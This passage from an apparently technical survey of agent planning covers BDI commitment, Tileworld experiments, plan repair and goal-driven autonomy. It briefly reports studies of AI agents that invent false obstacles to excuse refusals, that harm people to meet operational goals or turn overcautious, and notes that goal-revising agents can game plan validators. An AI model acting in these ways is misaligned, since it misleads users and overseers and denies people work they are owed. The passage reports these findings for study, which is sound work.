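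Knowing when to refuse seems to be a separate skill from completing tasks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one version and hold back on the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models were 21 percentage points more accurate when they should act than when they should hold back.

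An agent that refuses a task with conflicting goals may still give a false reason. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) describes agents that faced constraints they could not all satisfy and invented obstacles such as audit restrictions or system timeouts. A user who believes such an explanation may wait for the system to recover, when the only solution is to drop one of the demands.

Agents obey prohibitions much more often when nothing pushes them towards a violation. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which covers routine office work with customer records, agents passed every check for forbidden actions in 91.2% of 2,640 trials with at least one prohibition. Most failures came from leaving required work undone. But an agent that does nothing also passes every check for forbidden actions, so compliance figures need to be read alongside a measure of useful work.

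*ManagerBench* (2025) compares how models handle choices that would harm people with how they handle choices that would damage only objects. Many models chose options that would harm people to reach an operational goal. Others were overly cautious and gave up the goal even when only objects were at risk.

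## When an agent should keep its plan and when it should reconsider

The hospital robot commits to its route instead of comparing routes again at every junction, but it still has to respond to some changes along the way. Its designer therefore has to decide how readily it should reconsider the route.

### Why a limited agent needs intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that a reasoner with limited time needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires. An intention settles a question on which a desire is only one consideration, so the reasoner can stop weighing the question and work out how to act. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, gives the example of someone feeding a family of four for a weekend. The cook intends to make pasta on Saturday and needs ingredients, so they form an intention to go to the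 grocery store. The plan can stay incomplete, since the cook intends to buy cheese but hasn't decided how many grams.

Intentions also narrow later choices. Desires may conflict, but Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, note that a BDI agent's intentions must be consistent with one another. The agent can therefore ignore any option incompatible with what it already intends. A robot committed to D-A-B-D doesn't have to evaluate errands that would take it somewhere else.

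Bratman's remaining reason for keeping a plan is coordination. If the robot is committed to reaching ward B after ward A, a nurse can arrange to be there when it arrives. She couldn't do this if the robot might choose a different route at any junction. The robot's own later plans depend on its commitments in the same way.

Cariani thinks it hardly matters to someone designing an agent whether intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires, as some philosophers argue, because a record of commitments has a different function in the program from a record of desires.

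In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent, later known as IRMA. Its filter discards options that conflict with existing intentions, but a filter override can let an exceptional option through. In Cariani's example, a traveller has booked a trip to New York to see a musical when a favourite artist announces a concert in Washington. The override puts the concert back among the options. The traveller may still choose the musical, so reconsidering a plan doesn't always mean changing it.

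### What releases a commitment

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, defined commitment in logic. An agent has a persistent goal p if:

- it wants p to be true at some later time;
- it believes that p is not true now; and
- it will not give up the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

This commitment is so strong that if ward B cancels its linen, the robot will still deliver it, because the delivery is neither complete nor impossible. Cohen and Levesque therefore also defined a persistent goal that is relative to a further condition, q. The agent may drop such a goal when it stops believing q. For the linen delivery, q could be "ward B wants the linen".

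Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, described three commitment strategies, which differ in what releases the agent from an intention:

| Strategy | The agent keeps an intention until | The robot with linen for ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has achieved it | Keeps trying even if it knows that it can't reach the ward |
| Single-minded | it believes it has achieved it, or stops believing that it can | Gives up if it can't reach the ward, but not if the ward cancels |
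| Open-minded | it believes it has achieved it, or no longer has the goal | Gives up if the ward cancels |

An open-minded robot also gives up if it believes it can't reach the ward, because Rao and Georgeff allow an agent to have only goals it believes it can achieve.

All these conditions depend on what the agent believes, so a single-minded robot with a faulty door sensor may abandon a delivery it could have made. The strategies do not specify how often the agent should check the conditions, and checking whether a goal is still achievable can take as much computation as making a new plan. None of the strategies lets an agent drop its commitment merely because a better option has come up.

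### The BDI control loop

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, set out the loop that a BDI agent runs:

1. Read the sensors and update the beliefs.
2. Decide whether to reconsider. If not, go to step 6.
3. Generate options from the beliefs and the current intentions.
4. Filter the options to get a new set of intentions.
5. Check whether the current plan still suits the intentions and beliefs, and make a new one if it doesn't.
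6. Carry out the next action in the plan, then return to step 1.

The agent decides at step 2 whether to reconsider, and all the heavy computation comes after that. In this version, the agent doesn't check its plan unless it decides to reconsider. If the robot reaches ward A with 7 units of charge instead of the 8 it needs, it records the shortage in step 1, but if it then skips from step 2 to step 6, it still drives on and gets stranded. The test in step 2 has to be quick to compute because it runs before every action, but it also has to catch cases like this one.

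In *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999) say that an agent should ideally deliberate whenever doing so will change its intentions, and never otherwise. No agent can simply follow this rule, because it can't always tell beforehand whether deliberating will change anything. In their example, a simulated robot called Milou has to fetch potato crisps from two rooms in a food factory. Its navigation system constantly rates the current route from 0 to 1, and a drop in the rating makes the robot reconsider. When Milou finds the door to the nearer room closed, the rating drops to 0, then recovers to only 0.2 because the other way in goes through a cluttered corridor. Milou reconsiders and visits the farther room first. When it comes back, the door is still closed and the rating drops again. Milou reconsiders but has no alternative, so it keeps its intention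 and takes the corridor.

By the ideal, Milou should not have deliberated the second time, because nothing changed. But it could find that out only by looking at its options, so an agent has to rely on signs that deliberation is likely to be worthwhile. We can use the ideal to judge the agent afterwards.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated grid for testing how much commitment to a plan is useful. An agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes, some worth more than others, and has to steer around obstacles. Objects appear and disappear while it works, so a hole may vanish just before the agent gets there, or a more valuable one may open up nearby.

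The agent followed the IRMA design. Cariani describes two ways in which it could choose a hole. The simpler was to pick the one with the most points. The other divided a hole's score by the travel involved:

LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + Σ 2·dist(h, tᵢ))

Here a is the agent and the tᵢ are the tiles that would fill the hole. A 6-point hole 4 steps from the agent, with tiles 1 and 3 steps from the hole, has a value of 6 / (4 + 2 + 6) = 0.5. A 9-point hole 10 steps from the agent, with tiles 2 and 5 steps from the hole, has a value of 9 / (10 + 4 + 10) = 0.375, so the agent prefers the 6-point hole.

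Once the agent had chosen a hole to fill, its filter let through another hole only if it was worth at least a certain number of points more. Experimenters could change this threshold to make the agent more or less committed to its choice. Pollack and Ringuette noted that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is very simple. This was a problem in their first version, where the only kind of goal was to fill a hole, so the agent had little to deliberate about.

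In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simpler grid and a simpler form of commitment. A bold agent reconsidered only after finishing its current plan, a cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, and others reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating. Cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

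The time an agent spends planning also matters. Schut and Wooldridge repeated the comparison on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with 25 trials of 15,000 time steps. They measured effectiveness, which is the agent's score divided by the highest score it could in principle have achieved. They varied the world's rate of change from 1 to 80 and the time needed to make a plan from 0 to 4 time steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent was more effective until the rate of change reached about 28, when the cautious agent overtook it. As planning became slower, the cautious agent's effectiveness fell most. With a planning time of 4, a bold agent reaches a hole 10 moves away after 14 time steps, while a cautious agent needs 50 because it plans before every move.

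Oddly, the bold agent was ahead even when planning took no time, possibly because an agent that always heads for the nearest hole can waste steps by repeatedly changing direction as new holes appear.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports a larger experiment on an extended Tileworld. The agent now had to maintain its fuel supply, and it could carry several tiles at once, but this used fuel faster. It could also stockpile tiles, and it earned more points if a tile's shape matched the hole. The experiment combined 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination, or 7,854 trials in all.

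More committed agents tended to be more effective, but beyond a certain point extra commitment made no difference. The most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed one at every rate of change. The gap was statistically clearest at a rate of 20 (t = 7.0) and was not significant at the slowest and fastest rates (t = 1.1 and 0.7). Scores in the slowest world varied widely because the agent sometimes completed every task, while in the fastest world both agents failed at nearly everything.

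Pollack explains the rise and fall of the gap with two opposing effects. As the world speeds up, the agent sees more options and has less time to think about each, so ignoring most of them saves more time. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more.

These results don't quite agree with the earlier ones, since Pollack's least committed agent never overtook the most committed one. This is probably because the agents differed in more than their willingness to reconsider. Pollack's filter had an override for exceptional options, whereas a bold agent ignores everything until it finishes its plan. Her agents also had several kinds of goal to weigh, so interruptions may have hurt their performance more. A designer therefore can't use 28, or any other rate from these experiments, as the point at which an agent should become cautious.

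### Weighing the cost of thinking

Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, proposed a general rule for deciding when to think. They treat a piece of deliberation as an action that an agent can choose like any other. Schut and Wooldridge apply this to BDI agents. In simplified form, the value of a deliberation d is

value(d) = E[U(a_d)] − E[U(a_def)] − TC(d)

The default action, a_def, is the next step of the current plan, and a_d is the action the agent would take after deliberating. TC(d) is the time cost of deliberating. The agent should deliberate if the value of deliberating is positive, and otherwise carry on with its plan.

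Suppose the robot is on its way to ward B when it learns that the staff have moved some furniture. There is a 10% chance that reconsidering would lead to a plan worth 20 points more, and stopping to think loses the robot 1 point. The expected gain of 2 points is larger than that loss, so the robot should reconsider. If the chance were only 4%, the expected gain would be 0.8 points and the robot should drive on. Large stakes alone don't justify reconsidering, because if the robot is certain to reach the same decision, stopping to think only loses it a point.

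Applying the rule exactly would defeat its purpose. The agent can't know the value of a_d before deliberating, because a_d is the action it would choose afterwards. It can average over the possible results, but doing this for every line of thought, however long, may take far longer than deliberating. The agent could also calculate whether this calculation is worth the time, then whether that second calculation is, and so on. Russell and Wefald avoid this regress with two simplifications. The agent considers only single steps of thinking, and it values each as if it had to act immediately afterwards.

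Schut and Wooldridge simplify further by considering only one deliberation, which is whether to reopen the choice of intentions. For the Tileworld they use a very rough estimate. The agent reconsiders if

distance to the intended hole > average distance to a square / number of new holes expected since it last deliberated

If the average distance is 10 and the agent expects that four holes have appeared, the threshold is 2.5. The agent reconsiders if its target hole is 6 steps away and carries on if it is 2 steps away. The threshold is a guess at how close the nearest new hole might be, and the agent can calculate it without looking at the holes. The calculation requires the rate at which holes appear, and Schut and Wooldridge gave the agent this rate in advance.

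This adaptive agent beat both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change when planning was free. When planning took time, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. As expected, it reconsidered more often in worlds that changed faster. It also reconsidered more often when planning was slower, even though Russell and Wefald's rule treats the time spent thinking as a reason to think less. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is making a long plan. The result may also be partly due to their formula, which has no term for planning time. A slow planner expects more new holes to have appeared by the time it finishes, which lowers its threshold.

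### A cheaper trigger

Cariani objects that the two distances in this test are poor estimates of what they stand for. The test ignores how many points the holes are worth. It also makes an agent near the edge of the grid more committed than one in the middle, because the average distance to a square is greater from the edge. He doubts that such a comparison counts as reasoning about reasoning, since the agent only responds to a few conspicuous features of its surroundings.

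A test for whether to reconsider has to take less computation than deliberation, so it will sometimes be wrong. If such a test always predicted the result of deliberation, the agent wouldn't need to deliberate. Bratman argued that people mostly keep or reopen their intentions out of habit. In his view, keeping an intention without reflection is rational if it comes from a habit that is reasonable to have, so a single bad outcome doesn't show that the agent was wrong to persist.

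Cariani's own rule compares options on one feature at a time, using only features that the agent already knows or can estimate at almost no cost. An option reopens deliberation if, for some such feature i,

dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ

where dᵢ scores the option on that feature and τᵢ is the threshold. The comparison applies only to options that answer the same question, such as which hole to fill next. For the hospital robot, the features might be urgency and distance. An urgent request for blood would then make it reconsider its linen delivery before it had worked out a single new route.

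Pollack and Ringuette's threshold on points is a special case of this rule. But because the rule applies a separate threshold to each feature, an option that is slightly better in every respect can be much better overall without crossing any threshold. An option that is excellent in one respect and useless in all others will also keep interrupting the agent. Someone also has to set the thresholds. Cariani illustrates the rule with a worked Tileworld example but doesn't test it in simulations, which he says are urgently needed.

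### Teaching a language model when to plan

Many language-model agents behave like the cautious agent. ReAct, a common method, prompts the model to reason before each action. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.3-70B to plan every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on, or never. They tested it in two simulated environments. One was Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and tries to survive. The other was a search through a network of which the agent could see only the nearest part. In both, the model did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency.

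Their explanation is a version of Russell and Wefald's rule. A new plan is worth making if the expected improvement over the old one exceeds

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

Planning uses computation to generate text, delays action, and can make the agent's behavior unstable. Instability increases with how often the agent plans and decreases as its plans improve. An agent that keeps writing mediocre plans may turn back repeatedly or alternate between subgoals. Planning too often can therefore do harm even if it requires no computation, which is consistent with the Tileworld result that the bold agent did better when planning took no time.

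Paglieri and colleagues then trained a smaller language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to decide when to plan. It first imitated 1,024 Crafter games in which the larger model had planned at varying intervals. Imitation worked better when the examples included the written plans than when they contained only the same actions. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a method that rewards progress in the game and penalises plans for their length. At each step the model could either write a new plan before acting or act on the old one. It never calculated the formula, but the training favoured plans that improved progress enough to outweigh the penalty.

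The trained agent learned faster than one that never planned, and reached complex objectives more consistently. After reinforcement learning, it could also use plans written by people, and with their help it collected diamonds, which it couldn't do by itself. Imitation alone didn't teach it to use these plans.

Unlike the Tileworld, where holes can disappear while the agent is thinking, both environments wait while the language model writes, so delay had effectively no penalty. The language models are also old and fairly small, so the best frequency for a current agent may be quite different.

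Training also leaves the rule for reconsidering inside the language model, where a user can't read it. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) examined how far modern agents contain the control mechanisms of older designs, including BDI. They argue that a task field or a handoff between agents isn't a commitment in the BDI sense unless the software records why the commitment is still active and which events allow the agent to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon it.

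Fan and Lan found no general-purpose mechanism that covers the whole life of a commitment, though some research prototypes come close. They cite systems that combine a language model with an explicit belief-desire-intention (BDI) loop, and another that compares the agent's behaviour with a graph of its intentions and intervenes when the two diverge. One person did the grading, which Fan and Lan call provisional, and their sample of 8 families of agent software and 42 specialised systems doesn't rule out such a mechanism elsewhere.

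For the hospital robot, a task field might contain only "deliver linen to B". A fuller record could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Intention | Linen at B |
| Reason | Order from ward B |
| Drop if | Linen is at B, or the ward cancels the order |
| Reconsider if | Charge is below 8 units on leaving A |
| Suspend if | A member of staff tells the robot to stop |

A simple program can check the charge against this record before every drive. A language model given only the task field has to infer that a charge reading of 7 matters.

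## How plans and goals are revised after the world changes

The hospital robot has delivered its medicine at ward A and has 8 units of charge left, as its plan predicted. Then it finds the passage to ward B shut. The only other way to B leads back through the depot and takes 9 units, so the robot can't deliver the linen. It has to notice this, find a new plan and give up one of its goals.

### Noticing that a plan no longer works

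The quickest check is whether the next action's preconditions hold. This catches the shut passage if the designer made an open passage a precondition of driving. But it misses problems later in the plan, such as a reading of 7 units at A, which is enough for the next drive but not the one after it.

A fuller check covers everything the rest of the plan relies on. PLANEX, the program that monitored Shakey's plans, did this with the sets of conditions called kernels. It read them from a layout that Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, call a triangle table. Each row lists the facts that a step needs, and each column shows where those facts come from. For the robot's route, leaving out the battery, the table looks like this:

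| Needed for | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive to A | Robot at D | | | | | |
| 2. Unload medicine | Medicine on board | Robot at A | | | | |
| 3. Drive to B | Passage open | Robot at A | | | | |
| 4. Unload linen | Linen on board | | | Robot at B | | |
| 5. Drive to D | | | | Robot at B | | |
| Goals | | | Medicine at A | | Linen at B | Robot at D |

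To check whether the plan can continue from step 3, the monitor takes the row for step 3 and all the rows below it, but only the columns for the start and for steps 1 and 2. This gives four facts: the passage is open, the robot is at A, the linen is on board and the medicine is at A. The remaining steps will supply everything in the later columns. Battery charge must be checked separately because the amounts needed for the remaining drives add up.

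*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes PLANEX, which was designed to execute only the part of the plan that the task still required. If no kernel held, the system replanned to try to get back to the original plan. The triangle table also helped STRIPS solve later problems. STRIPS replaced the particular names in a plan with variables, so it could reuse all or part of that plan as a single large action in a new one.

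A full check can also reveal a problem earlier, when the agent has more options. Suppose the staff report the shut passage before the robot leaves the depot. "Passage open" is in the start column, so the monitor finds the problem at once. With 12 units at D, the robot can still deliver either item and return. If it learns about the passage only at A, it has already chosen the medicine, even if the linen was more urgent.

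Neither check reveals that a better option has appeared. Suppose the passage is open, and a second robot at A is about to go to B and has room for the linen. The first robot could hand over the linen and go home, using 4 units instead of 8. But every fact in its kernel still holds, so PLANEX would continue with the original plan. To notice the opportunity, an agent has to monitor its reasons for rejecting other plans as well as the conditions for its own. After an A* search, for example, it could store the fewest units each rejected route could use, along with the facts behind that estimate, and recalculate only when one of those facts changed. This works only for options that the model contains. If the model has no action for handing over linen, the first robot would treat the second only as an obstacle. An agent's commitment strategy determines whether it should reconsider a plan that still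 works when a better option appears.

### Replanning and repair

An agent that replans treats the current situation as a new initial state and searches again, ignoring its old plan. An agent that repairs its plan starts from the old one, removes what no longer works and fills the gaps. Neither method can help the robot while all three goals are hard, because no plan meets them all. If the staff allow it to drop the linen but still require it to return to the depot, the new plan is a single drive from A to D.

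Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argued that a new plan should also stay close to the old one. They measured the distance between an old plan π and a new plan π′ by counting the actions that appear in only one of them:

D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

The new plan removes three actions (driving from A to B, unloading the linen and driving from B to D) and adds one (driving from A to D), so its distance from the old plan is 3 + 1 = 4. No plan that gets the robot home is closer, because the robot can't perform any of the three old actions and has to add the new drive.

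The measure compares only plans that meet the current goals, so it depends on those goals being right. If the staff had also dropped the requirement to return, the closest plan would be to stay at A and do nothing, with a distance of 3. The distance also depends on how the designer names the actions. If both plans contained an action called "drive to D", regardless of where the drive starts, the distance would be 2. Because the measure ignores order, a plan with the same actions in reverse order would have a distance of 0, even if every delivery arrived at a different time.

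Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, give three reasons for keeping a revised plan similar to the original. The agent may have to tell others which actions it has cancelled, explain the changes to a supervisor, or run new simulations because its model is incomplete. They suggest that different ways of counting the changes suit different purposes. For someone who was relying on the robot's actions, only the cancelled ones matter, so the count would be 3. A supervisor also needs an explanation of the added drive, so the count would be 4.

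Fox and colleagues compared two ways of getting a stable plan, which were to plan again from scratch or to adapt the old plan. To adapt it, they used a program based on LPG, a planner that changes a flawed plan until it has no flaws and so can start from the old plan. The program looks for a plan near the old one but isn't guaranteed to find the nearest. In their experiments, adapting the old plan gave more stability than replanning and could also be faster. Later researchers found similar advantages for hierarchical plans.

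### Why keeping more of a plan can be harder

In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) showed mathematically that starting from a plan that almost succeeds has no provable advantage over planning from scratch in the worst case, although it seems a natural way to save work. If the planner must also be conservative, which means keeping as much of the old plan as possible, the task can be strictly harder than planning from scratch.

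Finding the plan closest to the old one can be harder than finding any plan that works. If the old plan is empty, its distance from a new plan is the number of actions in the new plan, so finding the nearest plan means finding a shortest one. In block stacking, it is easy to find some plan but hard to find a shortest one, so requiring the nearest plan makes the problem hard. After finding one repair, a planner still has to rule out every repair that keeps more of the old plan.

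This is consistent with the experiments of Fox and colleagues, because their program aimed for similarity without having to prove that it had achieved the most possible, and their test problems weren't worst cases. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse* (de Haan, Roubickova and Szeider, 2013) later identified situations in which reuse is provably tractable.

Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, presented the first method that guarantees the nearest repair. Their program, RESA, turns a repair problem into an ordinary planning problem with costs, much as Keyder and Geffner did for soft goals:

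1. Using an action from the old plan is free, up to the number of times the old plan contains it.
2. Any other action costs 1, as does any further repetition of an old one.
3. When the new plan is complete, a "switch" action rules out further changes to the world.
4. The planner then has to account for every old action it didn't use, at a cost of 1 each.

For the robot, the drive from A to D adds 1 and the three unused actions add 3, so the total is the distance of 4. An optimal planner minimises this total, so it finds the nearest plan. The battery still limits what the robot can do, but the charge a plan uses no longer affects the plan's score. RESA would choose one new drive of 8 units over two new drives of 2 units each.

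Saetti and Scala took problems from the 2018 planning competition and disturbed each initial state by executing one, two or five random actions. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem, either to plan from scratch or to repair a competition plan with RESA. The first three planners in the table guarantee the best plan by the measure they are given, and the last two do not:

| Planner | Problems | Solved from scratch | Solved with RESA |
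|---|---|---|---|
| A* without a heuristic | 318 | 118 | 189 |
| A* with h-max | 318 | 125 | 234 |
| Delfi1 | 318 | 243 | 229 |
| LAMA | 348 | 247 | 263 |
| BFWS | 348 | 173 | 175 |

RESA helped A* most, because the search tries the free actions of the old plan first. Using RESA and h-max, A* solved 85 of 106 problems after one random action and 72 after five, so the advantage shrank as the old plan became less relevant. Delfi1, which won the 2018 competition, solved slightly fewer problems with RESA than without it. Saetti and Scala suspect the planner spent too much time preparing the longer problem descriptions RESA produces.

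The repaired plans were usually much closer to the originals. In Spider, a domain based on the card game, Delfi1's plans differed from the originals by an average distance of 36.1 when it planned from scratch and 11.8 with RESA. But the guarantee holds only if the planner is optimal. In Termes, a construction domain with very long plans, LAMA's average distance rose from 605 to 1,160 with RESA. In one set of 54 Termes plans, LPG-adapt, the repair program that Fox and colleagues based on LPG, repaired all 54, while RESA with Delfi1 repaired 35.

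These figures are for two different tasks, since one planner looks for an efficient plan and the other for a plan similar to the original. A hospital might reasonably accept a less familiar route that uses half the battery charge. Five random actions are also a milder disturbance than losing a passage for the whole shift.

### Repairing a plan made from recipes

A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner builds its plan from a designer's methods, so a repair may also have to follow those methods, though how strictly is open to interpretation. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) showed that three recent programs solve three different versions of the repair problem.

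Suppose a task consists of actions a, b and c, and c becomes impossible after the agent has performed a and b. Another method achieves the task with a′, b′ and c′. The programs SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER treat the first attempt as a failure and start the task again, so the full sequence is a, b, a′, b′, c′. A third program, Rewrite, rejects this sequence because no combination of methods could have produced it. Rewrite accepts only a plan that could have been made at the start if the disturbance had been known in advance.

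The stricter rule matters in one of the test domains, where satellites take pictures. A satellite calibrates an instrument, which then loses its calibration before taking the picture. The methods always put an observation between two calibrations, so Rewrite correctly reports that its version of the problem has no solution, while the other two programs calibrate the instrument again.

SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER check different conditions after a disturbance. SHOPFixer keeps a graph of causal links and of the methods behind each action. It can use this graph to find the first condition that will fail, which may belong to a method that the agent has not yet started. IPyHOPPER simulates the remaining actions and checks only the actions' preconditions. It can therefore produce every repair that SHOPFixer can, as well as some that SHOPFixer would not allow.

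The additional repairs aren't always welcome, but a designer who uses methods to exclude unacceptable plans needs the fuller check. In the earlier example, a designer made a driving licence a precondition of the method for driving to New York. If the licence expires before the trip, every individual action is still possible. Under Zaidins and colleagues' definitions, IPyHOPPER would find nothing to repair, while SHOPFixer would detect that the method no longer applies.

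Zaidins and colleagues gave all three programs the same plans and disturbances. They used 20 problems about satellites, 20 about planetary rovers and 30 about a factory's orders. They ran each problem 50 times with a randomly chosen disturbance, and a program had five minutes to find a repair.

| Domain | SHOPFixer | IPyHOPPER | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Repaired all plans | Repaired all plans, usually fastest | Repaired most, and proved the rest impossible by its own definition |
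| Rovers | Most successful | Usually fastest, but often ran out of time on some problems | Least successful on several problems, rarely because of time |
| Factory orders | Repaired all plans | Ran out of time on some larger problems | Repaired all plans, but slowest |

Keeping the graph of causal links takes time, which wasn't worthwhile on small problems. But on the last rover problem, SHOPFixer repaired every plan, while IPyHOPPER repaired only 36%. When a repair fails, IPyHOPPER returns to its most recent choice, whereas SHOPFixer can jump back to the choice that caused the failure.

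Rewrite's slowness is weaker evidence because Zaidins and colleagues couldn't find a working version and had to write their own, and only one planner could handle the problems it produced. They add that Rewrite's inventors had aimed for a clean definition and hadn't yet worked on speed.

In the factory domain, the researchers first had to add an action that resets an order, because otherwise the plan could not have been repaired after many disturbances. Designers usually write planning models on the assumption that actions succeed, so the models often lack the actions an agent needs to recover when something goes wrong. If the robot has no action for picking up linen from the floor, no repair method can deal with linen that falls off.

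### Keeping promises to others

Talamadupula and colleagues credit Cushing and Kambhampati with the view that a new plan should preserve commitments, which are things that others rely on. For example, a nurse at ward B who has cleared a shelf for linen wants to know whether the robot will still bring it, not how many of the robot's original actions remain in the plan. A commitment can also arise from a deadline, or from money already spent on preparing part of the plan. An intention in a BDI agent, by contrast, concerns the agent's own choices.

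Similarity and commitments can favour different plans. Suppose the passage is shut to the robot, but a porter at A can take linen to B by the stairs. The robot could drive straight home with the linen, which has a distance of 4 from its old plan. Or it could unload the linen at A and then drive home, which has a distance of 5 because it adds two actions. The second plan is less similar to the old one, but ward B gets its linen. Even sending the nurse a message increases the distance, since that action wasn't in the old plan.

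Talamadupula and colleagues treat three approaches to replanning as versions of one problem. The initial state I and goals G change to I′ and G′, and the agent needs a plan for the new problem that also respects a set of constraints taken from the old plan. If the agent replans from scratch, this set is empty. If it tries to keep the new plan similar to the old one, the set contains a soft goal for each old action. If it tries to keep its commitments, the set contains a soft goal for each fact that others rely on, with a penalty if the new plan fails to achieve it.

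They compared these versions on 48 warehouse problems with up to 12 packages. Packages fell off their carriers at random, and forklifts and transports broke down. Replanning from scratch was faster than the other two by orders of magnitude. The similarity version kept the most old actions, but it generally also broke the most commitments. Its plans sometimes dropped the actions that others depended on, and some of the actions it kept no longer had the promised effect because the world had changed.

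The commitments in this experiment only roughly approximated real promises. They included any fact of certain types in the old plan, such as a forklift holding a package, and all had the same penalty. The speed comparison is also limited, because none of the versions reused any of the original search. RESA's results with A* suggest that reuse sometimes saves a lot of time. Talamadupula and colleagues cite Nebel and Koehler's proof to argue that the lack of reuse doesn't matter, but a worst-case proof can't show how much time reuse would have saved in this warehouse. The finding about broken commitments doesn't depend on speed, and is the better reason to state commitments explicitly instead of relying on a similar plan to keep them.

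### Forming new goals

So far, people have decided which goals the robot may drop. In goal-driven autonomy, an agent makes such decisions itself, and may also adopt goals that nobody gave it. It goes through four steps:

1. **Detect a discrepancy.** The robot expected an open passage and finds it shut.
2. **Explain it.** Cleaners may have closed the passage for ten minutes, or a fire alarm may have closed the doors.
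3. **Form a goal.** If the cause is cleaning, the robot might adopt the goal of trying the passage again later. If it is a fire, it might adopt the goal of keeping out of the escape route.
4. **Rank the goals.** The robot decides whether the new goal comes before its deliveries, waits until they are done or replaces them.

This cycle differs from ordinary replanning because the agent explains why its prediction failed. A planner that records only that a passage is shut produces the same plan whether the building is being cleaned or is on fire. The agent needs the explanation to judge what else is likely to be true and which goals have become important.

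*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* introduced this framework together with ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), an agent that runs the cycle. ARTUE combines an HTN planner with components that monitor the environment, explain surprises, generate goals and manage them. The researchers tested it in the TAO Sandbox, a simulation for training naval officers. The simulation runs in continuous time, the agent sees only part of the situation, and opponents and outside events can upset its plans. A designer could hardly list all these events in advance, so a fixed set of goals would seriously limit the agent.

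ARTUE performed well in these scenarios, and the evaluation found that each component was necessary. This supports the idea that planning, explanation and goal management serve different functions. An agent without the explanation step can detect that something is wrong but has little basis for choosing a new goal. However, the evidence comes from one simulation and doesn't show that an agent would form suitable goals in a hospital. Someone still has to specify that a fire calls for keeping out of the escape route, and set the priority of that goal.

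A mistaken explanation can also do more damage than a mistaken plan. If the robot mistakes a door the cleaners closed for a fire door, it may abandon a medicine delivery it could easily have completed and make a valid plan for the wrong goal.

### Replacing a goal with a similar one

In Michael Cox's work on goal transformation, an agent replaces a goal that has become unreachable with a similar one it can still reach, rather than dropping the goal altogether. The hospital robot could change "linen at B" to "linen at A, ready for the porter". It would then unload the linen at A and drive home, which is the same plan that kept the commitment to ward B.

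An agent with soft goals chooses from a list its designer wrote, but goal transformation can give it a goal that was not on the list, so it needs some way to judge how similar two goals are. If linen can't be delivered to ward B, leaving it at ward A is useful only if someone will carry it the rest of the way, even if A is the nearest ward. Leaving a controlled medicine at the wrong ward could be worse than returning it to the pharmacy.

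Changing a goal repeatedly is riskier than changing it once. A hospital robot might change "linen at B" to "linen at A", then to "linen at any ward", and finally to "linen somewhere in the hospital", which was true before it set out. Each change is small, but the last goal requires no work. A designer can reduce this risk by making the agent compare each new goal with the original, rather than the previous version, and report failure if the difference exceeds a set limit.

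### What this costs the operator

If an agent's goals are fixed, its operator knows what will be true if it succeeds, even without knowing which route it will take. If the agent can revise its goals, the operator can't be sure of the outcome either. A robot that starts a shift with three goals, and can keep or drop each one, could end the shift with any of 2³ = 8 sets of goals. If it can also replace each goal with either of two substitutes, there are 4³ = 64 possible sets. Once it can form new goals, the operator can't list the possibilities without knowing every rule for forming them and every explanation that could trigger those rules.

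Two identical robots can behave very differently because one has seen smoke and the other hasn't. An operator who doesn't know about the smoke can't tell by watching whether a robot that turns away from a ward is avoiding a fire or has a fault.

The operator can keep some of the flexibility and lose less predictability by making certain goals permanent, such as returning to the depot, and approving a short list of substitutes for the others. The robot can ask before making any other change, though asking takes time and doesn't help if nobody answers. It should also record each change with the discrepancy and explanation that led to it, so that a nurse who finds the linen at A can learn why it is there.

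The usual check on a plan is much weaker when the agent can also revise its goals. A validator tests whether a plan reaches the goals it is given, so an agent that supplies both can pass with any executable plan by choosing goals that the plan achieves. The operator therefore needs to keep the original goals where the agent can't change them, and have the validator report which of them the new plan doesn't meet.

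## Planning with learned models, and plans found inside trained networks

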